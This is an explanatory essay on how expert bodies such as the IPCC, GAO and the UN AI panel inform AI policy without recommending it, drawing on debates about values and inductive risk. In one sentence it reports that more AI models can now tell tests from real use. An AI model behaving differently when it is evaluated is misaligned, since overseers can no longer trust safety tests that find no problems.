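# From AI risk findings to policy options: how expert bodies inform decisions without making recommendations

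## What it means to inform a policy choice without recommending one

Governments that face a technical question often appoint a group of experts, called an assessment body, to gather the published research, judge how strong it is and report what it shows. Some assessment bodies also list actions a government could take and estimate what each would do. Many of them deliberately do not recommend an action, because the governments that set them up wanted help with the choice but wanted to make it themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In 2025 the UN General Assembly gave a new scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI) almost the same instruction.

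### One question written four ways

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of the research relevant to whether AI developers should have to let outsiders test a model before its release. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems turned up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Researchers often consider a risk assessment more likely to find problems when it includes independent review. Outside red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weak points) work with limited access but can notice different things from company staff.

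There is also evidence that testing before release has drawbacks and limits. A developer that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, and no such test can reveal every way a model may fail. More models can now distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to trust a test that finds no problems.

From this material an author can write four kinds of sentence:

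| Form | On outside testing | What a critic could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Developers hold safety information that outsiders lack, and as of February 2026 there are no standardised external audits of whether developers keep to their own safety frameworks. | The facts, or how sure the authors are of them |
| Policy option | A government could require developers of the most capable models to give an approved outside tester access before release. | Whether the action is lawful, workable and clear enough to assess |
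| Conditional statement | If the aim is to find dangerous capabilities before the public can use a model, this requirement does more for it than leaving the matter to developers. | The predicted effect |
| Recommendation | Governments should impose this requirement. | The predicted effect, or the importance given to safety against delay, cost and trade secrets |

A finding is a statement of what the evidence shows and how sure its authors are. The table gives a date for its finding because findings about AI quickly go out of date. The safety frameworks mentioned in that finding are documents in which developers describe how they plan to manage the risks of their most capable models. Most are recent, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues give for why outsiders have checked them so little.

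A policy option describes an action that a decision-maker could take, without recommending it. An option can't be true or false, but it can be too vague to be useful. "Strengthen outside scrutiny" doesn't specify who must do what, or by when, so nobody can estimate its effects. Leaving things as they are is also an option, which here means that developers keep deciding which outsiders to let in.

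Conditional statements have the form "if the aim is X, option A does more for it than option B". They are claims about cause and effect that evidence could disprove, even though they look like advice. For example, suppose the aim is to find dangerous flaws in a model, and the claim is that requiring tests by approved outside testers does more for it than leaving testing to developers. The claim could be wrong if the testers got three days and no access to the developer's internal results, because they might then find little that company staff had missed. A different aim can also reverse the ranking on the same evidence. Leaving testing to developers probably does more for someone who wants a useful model to reach hospitals as soon as possible. An assessment body that publishes only one of these statements has chosen the aim for its readers without saying so.

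A recommendation says that a decision-maker should take a given action, without making that conditional on what the decision-maker wants to achieve. Suppose everyone agreed that requiring tests before an AI model's release would delay each release by a month and would, once in several years, stop a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. One minister might think this clearly worth the delay. Another, whose country is trying to build an AI industry against rivals with no such rule, might think a month too long. They could disagree without either misreading the evidence, and more research on testing would not necessarily settle the matter.

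A sentence can recommend a policy without using the word "should". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), about the review by Bengio and colleagues, correctly notes that the review makes no specific policy recommendations. A few lines later, the page says that uncertainty about the pace of AI "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices to prepare society. This is advice, and it assumes that every reader shares the aim and does not compare the practices with any alternative. A government department is free to give such advice, but an assessment body instructed not to prescribe would find it harder to justify.

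A finding can also sound like a recommendation. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers have argued that third-party auditing could help strengthen risk management, given the problems with voluntary self-governance. This is a finding about what researchers argue. A reader in a hurry will probably take it to mean "experts want audits," but Bengio and colleagues have not endorsed the proposal themselves.

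### Five bodies with different jobs

Five bodies come up repeatedly in this kind of work, and two of them deal only with AI.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Governments started it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts helped with the second edition, which came out in February 2026, and the writers had full discretion over its content.

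The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal footing, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research on non-military AI and must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026, and UN staff expect the first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two AI bodies are less separate than their official documents suggest.

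The IPCC is the model people usually have in mind. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization created it in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. It assesses research that others have published and does none of its own. One of its three working groups deals with options for limiting greenhouse gas emissions.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) served the US Congress from 1972 until 1995, when Congress ended its funding. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Congress wanted OTA to provide an early indication of the likely good and bad effects of new technologies, and OTA's assessments also set out policy options.

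The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, took over part of OTA's work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 it opened a larger office for science and technology, again at the direction of Congress.

Expert bodies offer different help to a reader who wants to know what a government could do about outside testing. Bengio and colleagues mainly report findings. They describe the practices that developers and regulators already use, such as audits, red-teaming and staged releases, and say where evidence of their effect is missing. They call their discussion of risk management "descriptive" and put policy recommendations outside its scope. They also do not turn those practices into a list of actions governments could take. The UN panel has also produced mostly findings so far.

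GAO describes its technology assessments as offering policy options, whether to promote a technology or to regulate its effects on society. Jordan Smith of the trade publication MeriTalk reported on one such list, about AI tools in patient care, which uses the word "could" throughout. One option is that policymakers "could collaborate" with the relevant parties to clarify who oversees the tools after hospitals start using them. The last option is that policymakers could maintain the status quo and let current efforts deal with the problems, which might benefit hospitals that already use AI.

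But GAO also often makes recommendations. In December 2023, it made 35 recommendations to 19 federal agencies on carrying out federal AI requirements. An agency under audit already has requirements to meet, so GAO can recommend actions without choosing the goal. With a new technology, Congress may not yet have decided what it wants, so GAO has to describe what could be done if Congress wanted a particular outcome.

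A body that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" may inform a choice but may not say which choice to make. The phrase is often misread as allowing only facts. When the IPCC (2010) used it in a statement on its principles, the same sentence covered options for adapting to climate change and for limiting it. In its governing principles, the IPCC (1998) asks for reports that are "neutral with respect to policy", but adds that they may need to deal objectively with factors relevant to applying particular policies. The phrase therefore allows options and conditional statements, so an AI body that reports only findings is doing less than it permits.

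### Why governments leave out the recommendation

One reason for expert bodies to inform a policy choice without recommending one is that voters can remove legislators who choose badly but cannot remove an expert panel. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained to a congressional hearing that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions about scientific resources that he thought belonged by law to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also objected that committees took advice from the same scientists who had proposed a programme and would spend its money. He wanted Congress to have independent advisers and then decide for itself. OTA's founding statute likewise intended the office's information to be a "factor" in Congress's deliberations. Bartlett's argument also applies to questions such as how much delay a safer model is worth and who should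 pay for it.

Rival governments also need to be able to use the same text. The UN panel has members from the United States, China, Russia, India and Iran, among others, and the UN General Assembly set it up without a vote. These governments seem unlikely to accept a common text on whether to force companies to open their models to outside testers, but they could more easily accept a common account of what such testers have found. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point when they note that the level of risk people find acceptable may vary by region because political contexts differ. There is some sign that this approach works. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the UN panel's job as recording where scientists agree and disagree, as a basis for policy discussion. That is one university's view rather than a government's, though, and agreeing on a starting point for talks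 is easier than agreeing on policy.

Expert bodies also withhold recommendations to preserve trust. An expert who takes one side on a contested policy gives people on the other side a reason to discount the science as well. The political scientist Roger Pielke calls an expert who widens or clarifies the range of choices, instead of narrowing it, an honest broker. The worry about trust is reasonable, but withholding recommendations did not protect OTA from charges of bias. Many people found its reports balanced and authoritative, but some critics called them biased and said that the office answered only to a narrow constituency in Congress. The UN General Assembly did not rely only on withholding recommendations to protect trust in the AI panel. It also requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and allows no more than two members to share a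 nationality or an employer.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A minister in that position most wants to know how much evidence is enough. Findings alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on which mistake would be worse. Even the description of the problem can favour one choice. The United Nations AI panel's report also describes an evidence dilemma, but its executive summary mentions only the danger of being too late. Both descriptions are presented as findings, but a reader of the summary will come away more inclined to act.

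### From mandate to use

The work has six stages: mandate, findings, options, consequences, review and use. The stages overlap because reviewers send authors back to earlier ones, and some bodies skip one or two.

An expert body's mandate sets the question and its limits. Because the General Assembly confined the UN panel to non-military AI, its members cannot assess outside testing of military models, however much that might matter. Authors then turn studies into findings. Next, someone has to draw up the options, and outside testing can be arranged in several ways. A government could cover all models or only the most capable, use a public institute or private firms as testers, and publish the results or keep them confidential. It could also change nothing.

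At the consequences stage, analysts estimate how each option would affect safety, speed, cost and secrecy. The evidence on AI is thinnest at this stage. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 put transparency duties on developers, but Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how such new requirements will affect company practice or risk.

In a review, people other than the authors check the draft. Reviewers for the *International AI Safety Report* included subject experts, an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, civil society groups and companies. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a testing rule would bind all of them. The writers decided which comments to act on. The IPCC's rules also call for review by governments. How much power reviewers should have over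 the text is a separate dispute.

Decision-makers choose how to use the findings. The UN panel's findings were due to be presented to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN News (2026) reported that, at the launch a few days earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres said of the science that "what we do with it is now up to all of us". He then told governments "do not wait", a recommendation that came from him rather than from the panel's report.

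## Can experts leave the value judgements to others?

An assessment body that makes no recommendations relies on experts to establish the facts and governments to decide what matters. This works only if the experts can establish the facts without first deciding what matters. Philosophers use the term "value-free ideal" for the claim that experts should work this way. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) defines it as the principle that moral and political values should not help to justify a scientific finding. Betz defends the ideal on democratic grounds, arguing that if experts' values shape the findings that politicians act on, a handful of experts have helped to set society's goals.

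The ideal is narrower than its name suggests. Its defenders accept that values influence which questions scientists study, which experiments they may do on people and how society uses the results. They also accept "epistemic" values such as consistency and reliability, which serve the pursuit of knowledge. The dispute is over whether moral and political values should also influence how scientists choose a method, record data and decide what the data show. The philosopher Matthew Brown says that most specialists reject the ideal even in this narrow form, but that the consensus is incomplete.

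### How strong the evidence has to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic case against the ideal in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Comparing a death with a broken buckle is a moral judgement, so Rudner concludes that scientists make moral judgements as scientists.

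Earlier critics pointed out that scientists are biased and choose topics for personal reasons. Rudner thought these arguments weak, because a defender of the ideal can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science and that bias is a fault to correct. His own argument applies even to a perfectly disciplined scientist, who still needs a cut-off for accepting a hypothesis. In many fields the cut-off is a significance level of 5%, which means that if there were no real effect, about one test in twenty would still appear to find one. Rudner quotes the admission in a statistics textbook that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

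A short calculation shows how the cost of a mistake sets the cut-off. Suppose experts think there is a probability *p* that a new AI model would give criminals substantial help in breaking into computer networks, and a government has to decide whether to delay its release. If the government delays a harmless model, the false alarm costs F. If it lets a dangerous model through, the missed danger costs M. Delaying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F, and not delaying has an expected cost of *p* × M. Delay is therefore better when

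*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F, which is the same as *p* > F / (F + M).

Now suppose the experts' estimate is 0.3 and two governments read it.

| How the government compares the two mistakes | Threshold | Expected cost of delaying | Expected cost of not delaying | Better choice at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm (M = 9F) | 0.1 | 0.7F | 2.7F | Delay |
| The two mistakes are equally bad (M = F) | 0.5 | 0.7F | 0.3F | Don't delay |

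Both governments have understood the evidence and chosen sensibly. The formula is simplified because it counts no loss from correct decisions. If delay would have prevented only part of the harm, or would have caused losses of its own even with a dangerous model, M should be how much worse off the government is for not having delayed.

If an assessment body responds to the same estimate by writing "this model is dangerous", it has used a threshold below 0.3. If it writes "the evidence does not show that this model is dangerous", it has used a threshold above 0.3. In both cases the body has decided for its readers how bad each mistake would be, even though the sentence looks like a plain finding.

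### Reporting a probability instead

The obvious remedy is to publish the 0.3 and let each government apply its own threshold. Jeffrey (1956) argues for this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* and rejects Rudner's premise that scientists accept hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The evidence that it is free of active virus may be good enough for a veterinarian to give it to a monkey but not for a physician to give it to a child.

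A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will therefore serve one of them badly. Applying the stricter standard to everyone doesn't solve this, since the veterinarian would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should give both of them the same probability and let them decide. This approach suits an international assessment body particularly well, because its readers face many more decisions than the two in Jeffrey's example, and the body can't know what most of them are.

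Rudner considered this remedy in 1953, three years before Jeffrey's paper. He objected that a scientist who states that the probability is 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.3. The scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for that number is strong enough, which again requires a value judgement.

Jeffrey replied that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. The lack of such a theory is a serious problem for assessing AI risk, because experts often have no long record of similar cases from which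 to calculate a probability.

Jeffrey's reply seems consistent but hard for an advisory body to follow, because a body that publishes "30%" has committed itself to that figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but repairs it for advice to policymakers. She generalises his assumption about the form in which scientists must report results, and strengthens his answer about probabilities by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. An adviser may be privately undecided between two estimates and still have to publish something.

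How much this matters depends on the reader. If the experts report 0.3 when 0.35 would have been more accurate, neither government in the table should decide differently. A third government, which considers a missed danger twice as bad as a false alarm, has a threshold of one third, so the same error changes its decision. Reporting a probability thus moves most of the value judgement to the reader, but the experts still have to decide how carefully to estimate the number.

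### Choices made before the final estimate

The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument and applied it to earlier stages of research. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she argues that scientists can be wrong when they choose a method, classify an observation or interpret a result, as well as when they accept a conclusion. A reader who sees only the final estimate can't undo those choices.

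Douglas's main example concerns dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years, kept a fourth group as a control, and examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, as she recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. If a pathologist counts too few borderline slides as cancer, dioxin will look safer than it is and regulators may protect people too little. Counting too many leads to needless and expensive regulation. One of the re-examinations, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

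Choosing a significance level involves the same trade-off. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Researchers can reduce both only by improving the experiment, for example by using more animals. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) likewise argues that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. People who test AI models probably face such trade-offs too. When a model gives a partly correct answer to a request for help with a cyberattack, someone has to decide whether to count it as dangerous help, and the total number of dangerous answers depends on many such decisions.

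Douglas still limits how values may influence scientists. She distinguishes a direct role, in which a value is itself the reason for a choice, from an indirect role, in which it affects how much evidence a scientist demands. Values may play a direct role when scientists refuse to experiment on people without their consent, but only an indirect role when scientists decide what the data show. A pathologist may ask for clearer signs of cancer because a false alarm would be costly, but may not treat the cost of regulation as evidence that the rat was healthy. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a pathologist doing either would write "no tumour" for a borderline slide. Readers can check which happened only if pathologists say in advance how they will classify unclear cases.

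Douglas argues that scientists often can't estimate the uncertainty at each step and carry it through to the final result. For example, studies of disease in large populations often take the cause of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Even where scientists can estimate the error, they have to decide whether the estimate is good enough, as Rudner argued.

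Someone other than the scientists could make the moral judgements, but Douglas thinks the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. The overseers would have to take part during the research, because scientists have already classified the data by the time a report reaches a minister. Ministers also lack the training to interpret raw data. Since governments act on what scientists tell them, Douglas thinks scientists have the same duty as anyone else to consider the foreseeable results of a mistake. In her view, decision-makers still choose the policy, but experts must weigh the consequences of some possible errors for them and should do so openly.

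### Hedging the claims

Betz replies that this argument assumes advisers must accept or reject plain claims such as "dioxins cause cancer", when they could make hedged claims instead. They could report the full range of results from different readings of ambiguous data, repeat the analysis with each plausible model, and show the results at several significance levels. Where they can't defend a probability, they can say that an outcome is possible or that nobody has been able to rule it out, an option missing from Jeffrey's proposal.

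Betz also recommends conditional statements, including those with a value in the "if" clause. An adviser can say that a measure is advisable given certain moral assumptions without holding those assumptions. Betz notes that Douglas herself favours this way of reporting. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, extends the idea to packages of policies, each built to serve a different social goal. The adviser states the values as separate premises without endorsing them.

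Douglas (2009) had anticipated the hedging defence. In *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, the opening chapter of *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, she stresses that there is always a gap between evidence and theory. Later in the book she argues that hedging only moves the gap, because a scientist still has to judge that the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Deciding that some remaining uncertainty doesn't matter, she adds, "is always a moral judgment".

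Betz replies that advisers can keep weakening a claim until no practical doubt is left. Policymakers need not doubt that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns, even if philosophers can imagine otherwise, and a sufficiently hedged claim can be just as secure. At the extreme, an adviser can report that nobody knows what an option would do. Betz's practical model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding, from processes that scientists hardly understand to variables with a full probability distribution, and suggests a different kind of statement for each.

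In the example of the AI model, suppose the experts replace their estimate of 0.3 with a range from 0.2 to 0.4. They take less risk of being wrong, and both governments still know what to do, because the whole range lies above one government's threshold of 0.1 and below the other's threshold of 0.5. If the experts still worry about being wrong and widen the range to between 0.05 and 0.6, they reduce that risk further, but the range now includes both thresholds, so neither government can tell from it whether to delay the release.

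The experts could print both ranges and explain which assumptions the narrow one depends on. Betz would approve, and it is better than printing either range alone. But they still have to choose which assumptions to vary and which remote possibilities to mention, because a report that mentions every possibility will probably go unread. That choice depends partly on how bad it would be to leave something out. So Betz seems right that a careful body can leave the largest value judgement, the ratio of M to F, to others, but Douglas also seems right that the experts must still make smaller ones. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, takes a similar middle position, arguing that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values, rather than exclude them, when accepting or rejecting claims.

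Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or money to identify every uncertainty, and treats the ideal as something to approach. A body that claims to have reached it takes a risk. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that in regulation, a party with enough money can nearly always find a qualified expert to make a reasonable technical case for another method or for more data. An agency that has promised to follow the science alone then has no good way to explain why it stopped gathering evidence and acted.

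### Pielke's four roles

The argument over inductive risk concerns single findings. Roger Pielke instead distinguishes four roles for experts, based on what they are trying to do when they deal with politicians. In his online series *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he calls these roles ideal types and gives some idea of when each is useful.

| Role | What the expert does | Example: outside testing of AI models | When it fits |
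|---|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research without trying to engage with policy | Studies why models behave differently in tests | When nobody expects the work to be useful, which Pielke thinks rarely happens |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from decision-makers | Reports how many flaws outside testers found that company staff had missed | When research can answer the question |
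| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to one option | Argues for a law that requires outside tests | When the expert openly wants a particular outcome |
| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the choice | Sets out several possible testing rules, and the case of no rule, with their consequences | When politics is deadlocked or highly technical and advocates have not already covered the options |

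Pielke also describes a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He recommends against this role but considers open advocacy essential to democracy. Still, in the closing chapter of *The Honest Broker* (2007), he warns that advocacy threatens to crowd out the other roles, especially brokering.

An expert's right role depends largely on how much people agree about values. Everyone in the path of a tornado wants to survive, so an expert who says where it is heading has nearly settled what to do. But more facts about fetal development will not resolve the moral disagreement over abortion. Pielke uses the term "linear model" for the belief that agreement on facts leads to agreement on policy. In *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book for The New Atlantis, Jonathan Adler (2007) explains that the model can work when there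 are few options and people broadly share values. In *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Dotson (2022) reads Pielke as leaving experts a choice between advocacy and brokering when values conflict and the evidence is uncertain. Rules for outside testing of AI models involve both conflicting values and uncertain evidence. A panel that only answers factual questions about testing is acting as an arbiter in a dispute that facts probably can't settle.

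Some reviewers welcomed the honest broker, including Lackey (2008), who in *Scientists and Democracy* found the case for the role compelling and thought Pielke had treated the alternatives fairly. But a broker has to choose which options to describe, because no report can cover them all. Governments could arrange outside testing alone in far more ways than a report could describe. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, quote a warning from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". A broker who describes five ways to test models but no way to limit their use has made a value judgement before comparing any options.

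It is also doubtful that anyone can be so impartial. Bruce Smith (2008), in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, compares an expert with no institutional interest, agenda or prior values to a unicorn. He recalls asking the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they would consult first on a technical issue. Both named their favourite lobbyist, who knew the subject, responded quickly and would lose their trust if they were misled.

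Pielke's account answers some of this. He asks a broker to clarify the choice and only sometimes to expand it, so an incomplete list isn't a failure in itself. He uses "honest" to mean committed to helping decision-makers see what they could do, rather than free from values. He agrees that one person can hardly ever play the role, since individuals have biases and nobody knows everything relevant to a policy. He therefore assigns it to committees, ideally authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers. His favourite comparison is a travel website, which lists the flights people could take and leaves them to pick one.

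The comparison also shows that his answers leave open which options are included and in what order. A travel company chooses what its website lists first, and one that sells only flights won't list the train. A committee of people who disagree is more likely to notice a missing option, but may still overlook it. Smith points out that the IPCC is the kind of broad committee Pielke recommends, yet Pielke accuses it of stealth advocacy. A diverse membership evidently isn't enough to prevent such advocacy.

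Dotson suggests that experts could stop trying to appear neutral. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought every analysis serves some group's interests and wanted analysts to be "thoughtful partisans", open about their side but working to solve shared problems. Dotson's example is an institute in Massachusetts that helps companies find affordable replacements for toxic chemicals. It makes progress without first getting everyone to agree on how dangerous each chemical is. This approach might work for a national institute that helps AI developers improve their tests. It would be much harder for a UN panel, which needs rival governments to accept the same text.

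### Revising the aims as well as the means

Pielke's broker describes what could be done, and decision-makers then choose according to their own preferences. Edenhofer and Kowarsch object that people often can't know whether they want an aim until they have seen what it takes to achieve it. They reject the model in which politicians choose the goals and experts find the means. They also think experts can't report facts alone, because ordinary terms in assessments, such as "risk", "vulnerability" and "efficiency", involve moral judgements. Betz acknowledges that his defence of hedging does not address this objection.

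Their alternative, the pragmatic-enlightened model, builds on the American philosopher John Dewey's view that people should judge ideas by their practical consequences. In an assessment, researchers and the people affected by a problem first define it together. They then identify possible means of addressing it and trace the effects of each, including delayed effects, side effects and benefits for other aims. The resulting report presents several policy pathways, each combining aims with the means of reaching them. Policymakers choose after a public debate. Once a policy has been in force for a while, researchers study its actual effects and use the results in the next assessment.

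Edenhofer and Kowarsch illustrate this with a hypothetical climate policy. A government aims to keep global warming below 2 °C at the lowest cost, using carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. Energy from crops turns out to be cheap, so farmers plant a lot of these crops. Clearing land for them releases greenhouse gases, which cancels part of the benefit, and food prices may rise. But burning less fossil fuel also makes the air cleaner. The government now has to add food security to its aims. If even the best available means have severe side effects, it may need to reconsider the 2 °C target.

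An assessment of outside testing could develop in a similar way. Suppose the aim is to find dangerous capabilities, and the most effective rule gives testers complete access to a model. Analysts might discover that every extra person with access makes theft of the model more likely. Security would become a second aim, and a government might accept a less thorough test to reduce the risk of theft. A conditional statement that mentioned only dangerous capabilities would have been true, but it would have pointed the government towards a rule it didn't want.

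PIK's summary of the proposal, in *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, says that when an option has strong adverse effects, the goal itself should be critically re-examined. If experts did this alone, they would be close to recommending that a government drop its target. To guard against this, Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that researchers cannot settle which climate target is right, and they leave negotiating a compromise entirely to policymakers. Experts can show that two aims conflict, but fair democratic procedures have to determine how much of one to give up for the other.

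The model still has the problem of selection, because researchers can examine only a few pathways. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want policymakers and other affected groups to help choose them, and the selection to reflect the main political positions in the dispute. This gives more people a say in defining the alternatives, though groups that are not included still have none.

The model is also slow and expensive. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say it already guides the IPCC's working group on limiting emissions to some extent, but researchers still poorly understand the effects of existing climate policies. They add that some governments resist having their policies evaluated. AI policy has an even shorter record, so a map of AI pathways would have large gaps for now. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think rough estimates are still useful on such a map if readers can see which parts are rough.

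### What each view leaves to decision-makers

The views differ in how much an assessment body has to settle before it publishes.

| View | What the body settles | What it can leave to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Rudner | Whether the evidence is strong enough, given the cost of a mistake | What to do about an accepted finding |
| Jeffrey | The probability | The threshold for acting |
| Douglas | Which errors to guard against in methods, data and interpretation | The policy, and how to weigh the uncertainty that the report states |
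| Betz | How far to hedge each claim | All moral and political weighing, including how much risk to accept |
| Pielke's honest broker | Which options to describe, and their likely consequences | The choice among them |
| Edenhofer and Kowarsch | Which pathways to map, with help from those affected, and how the aims conflict | The aims, the compromise between them and the choice of pathway |

None of these arrangements works if the law turns a finding directly into a decision. Adler criticises Pielke for writing as if scientists could usually choose their role, when some laws fix it in advance. His example is the US Clean Air Act, under which a finding by the Environmental Protection Agency that a pollutant endangers public health automatically triggers regulation. In the 1970s this forced the agency to spend effort on rules for lead from smelters, although lead from vehicles was the greater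 threat. Such laws also give interest groups a strong reason to fight over the science, because the finding determines the policy. A law that banned any AI model an expert panel found "dangerous" would put the panel in the same position. Even if it hedged its report as carefully as Betz wants, it would still have to decide whether 0.3 was enough to call a model dangerous.

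## Who sets the question, writes the text and approves it

Expert bodies differ in who decides whether a word such as "dangerous" stays in a report. Any member government can object to the wording of an IPCC summary. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves the decision to its writers, under a Chair who is responsible for the result. The UN's scientific panel on AI says its members also make this decision themselves, although the resolution that created the panel leaves the matter open.

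| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the work | The UN General Assembly | The UK government, following the 2023 Bletchley summit | The member governments, which also agree on the outline of each report |
| Who picks the experts | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | The Chair picks the writers (under the 2024 rules), and governments nominate a separate advisory panel | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them |
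| What is out of scope | Military AI and policy prescriptions | Policy recommendations and, since 2026, topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | New research and policy prescriptions |
| Who may change the text | The members, by their own account | The writers and the Chair | The authors in the full report, and governments too in the summary |
| Who answers for it | The panel | The Chair | The authors for the full report, and governments jointly with them for the summary |

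### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote, but it did vote on the panel's members. The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of regions and genders and no UN employees. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on his list. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The members' three-year term began that day.

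The US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting where the panel presents its report, "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about what governments might do with its findings, because they hear them at a meeting about governance.

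Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, saying that he had close links to Russian institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank. Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. That promise can't remove the influence of a government that controls someone's career, or of an employer. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on private-sector knowledge without creating conflicts of interest, which is difficult in a field where companies employ so many experts.

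The resolution lets governments comment on the panel's work through the General Assembly, which the co-chairs update up to twice a year. But it has no clause on who approves the report. The members wrote in a disclaimer to their first report, in July 2026, that the panel "exercised full discretion" over the content. No government has formally granted them that discretion, though none appears to have the power to edit the text either.

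Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says the gap arose because developing and richer countries couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides' public statements in August 2025 fit his account. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, stresses sovereignty and warns against mistaking their flexibility for a compromise on core priorities, while Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stresses scientific independence.

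The panel therefore has to write its own rules. On the day of the appointments, the British delegate urged members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. Five months later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the first report still didn't explain how members had settled disagreements over its content, or how the panel managed their outside interests. The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that nobody has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell from this which findings divided the members or how many objected.

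Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its method for choosing topics and each member's declaration of interests. They do not claim that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it, so the criticism doesn't come from people who want it to fail. The criticism is also fairly easy to answer, since the panel could publish most of this information without asking any government.

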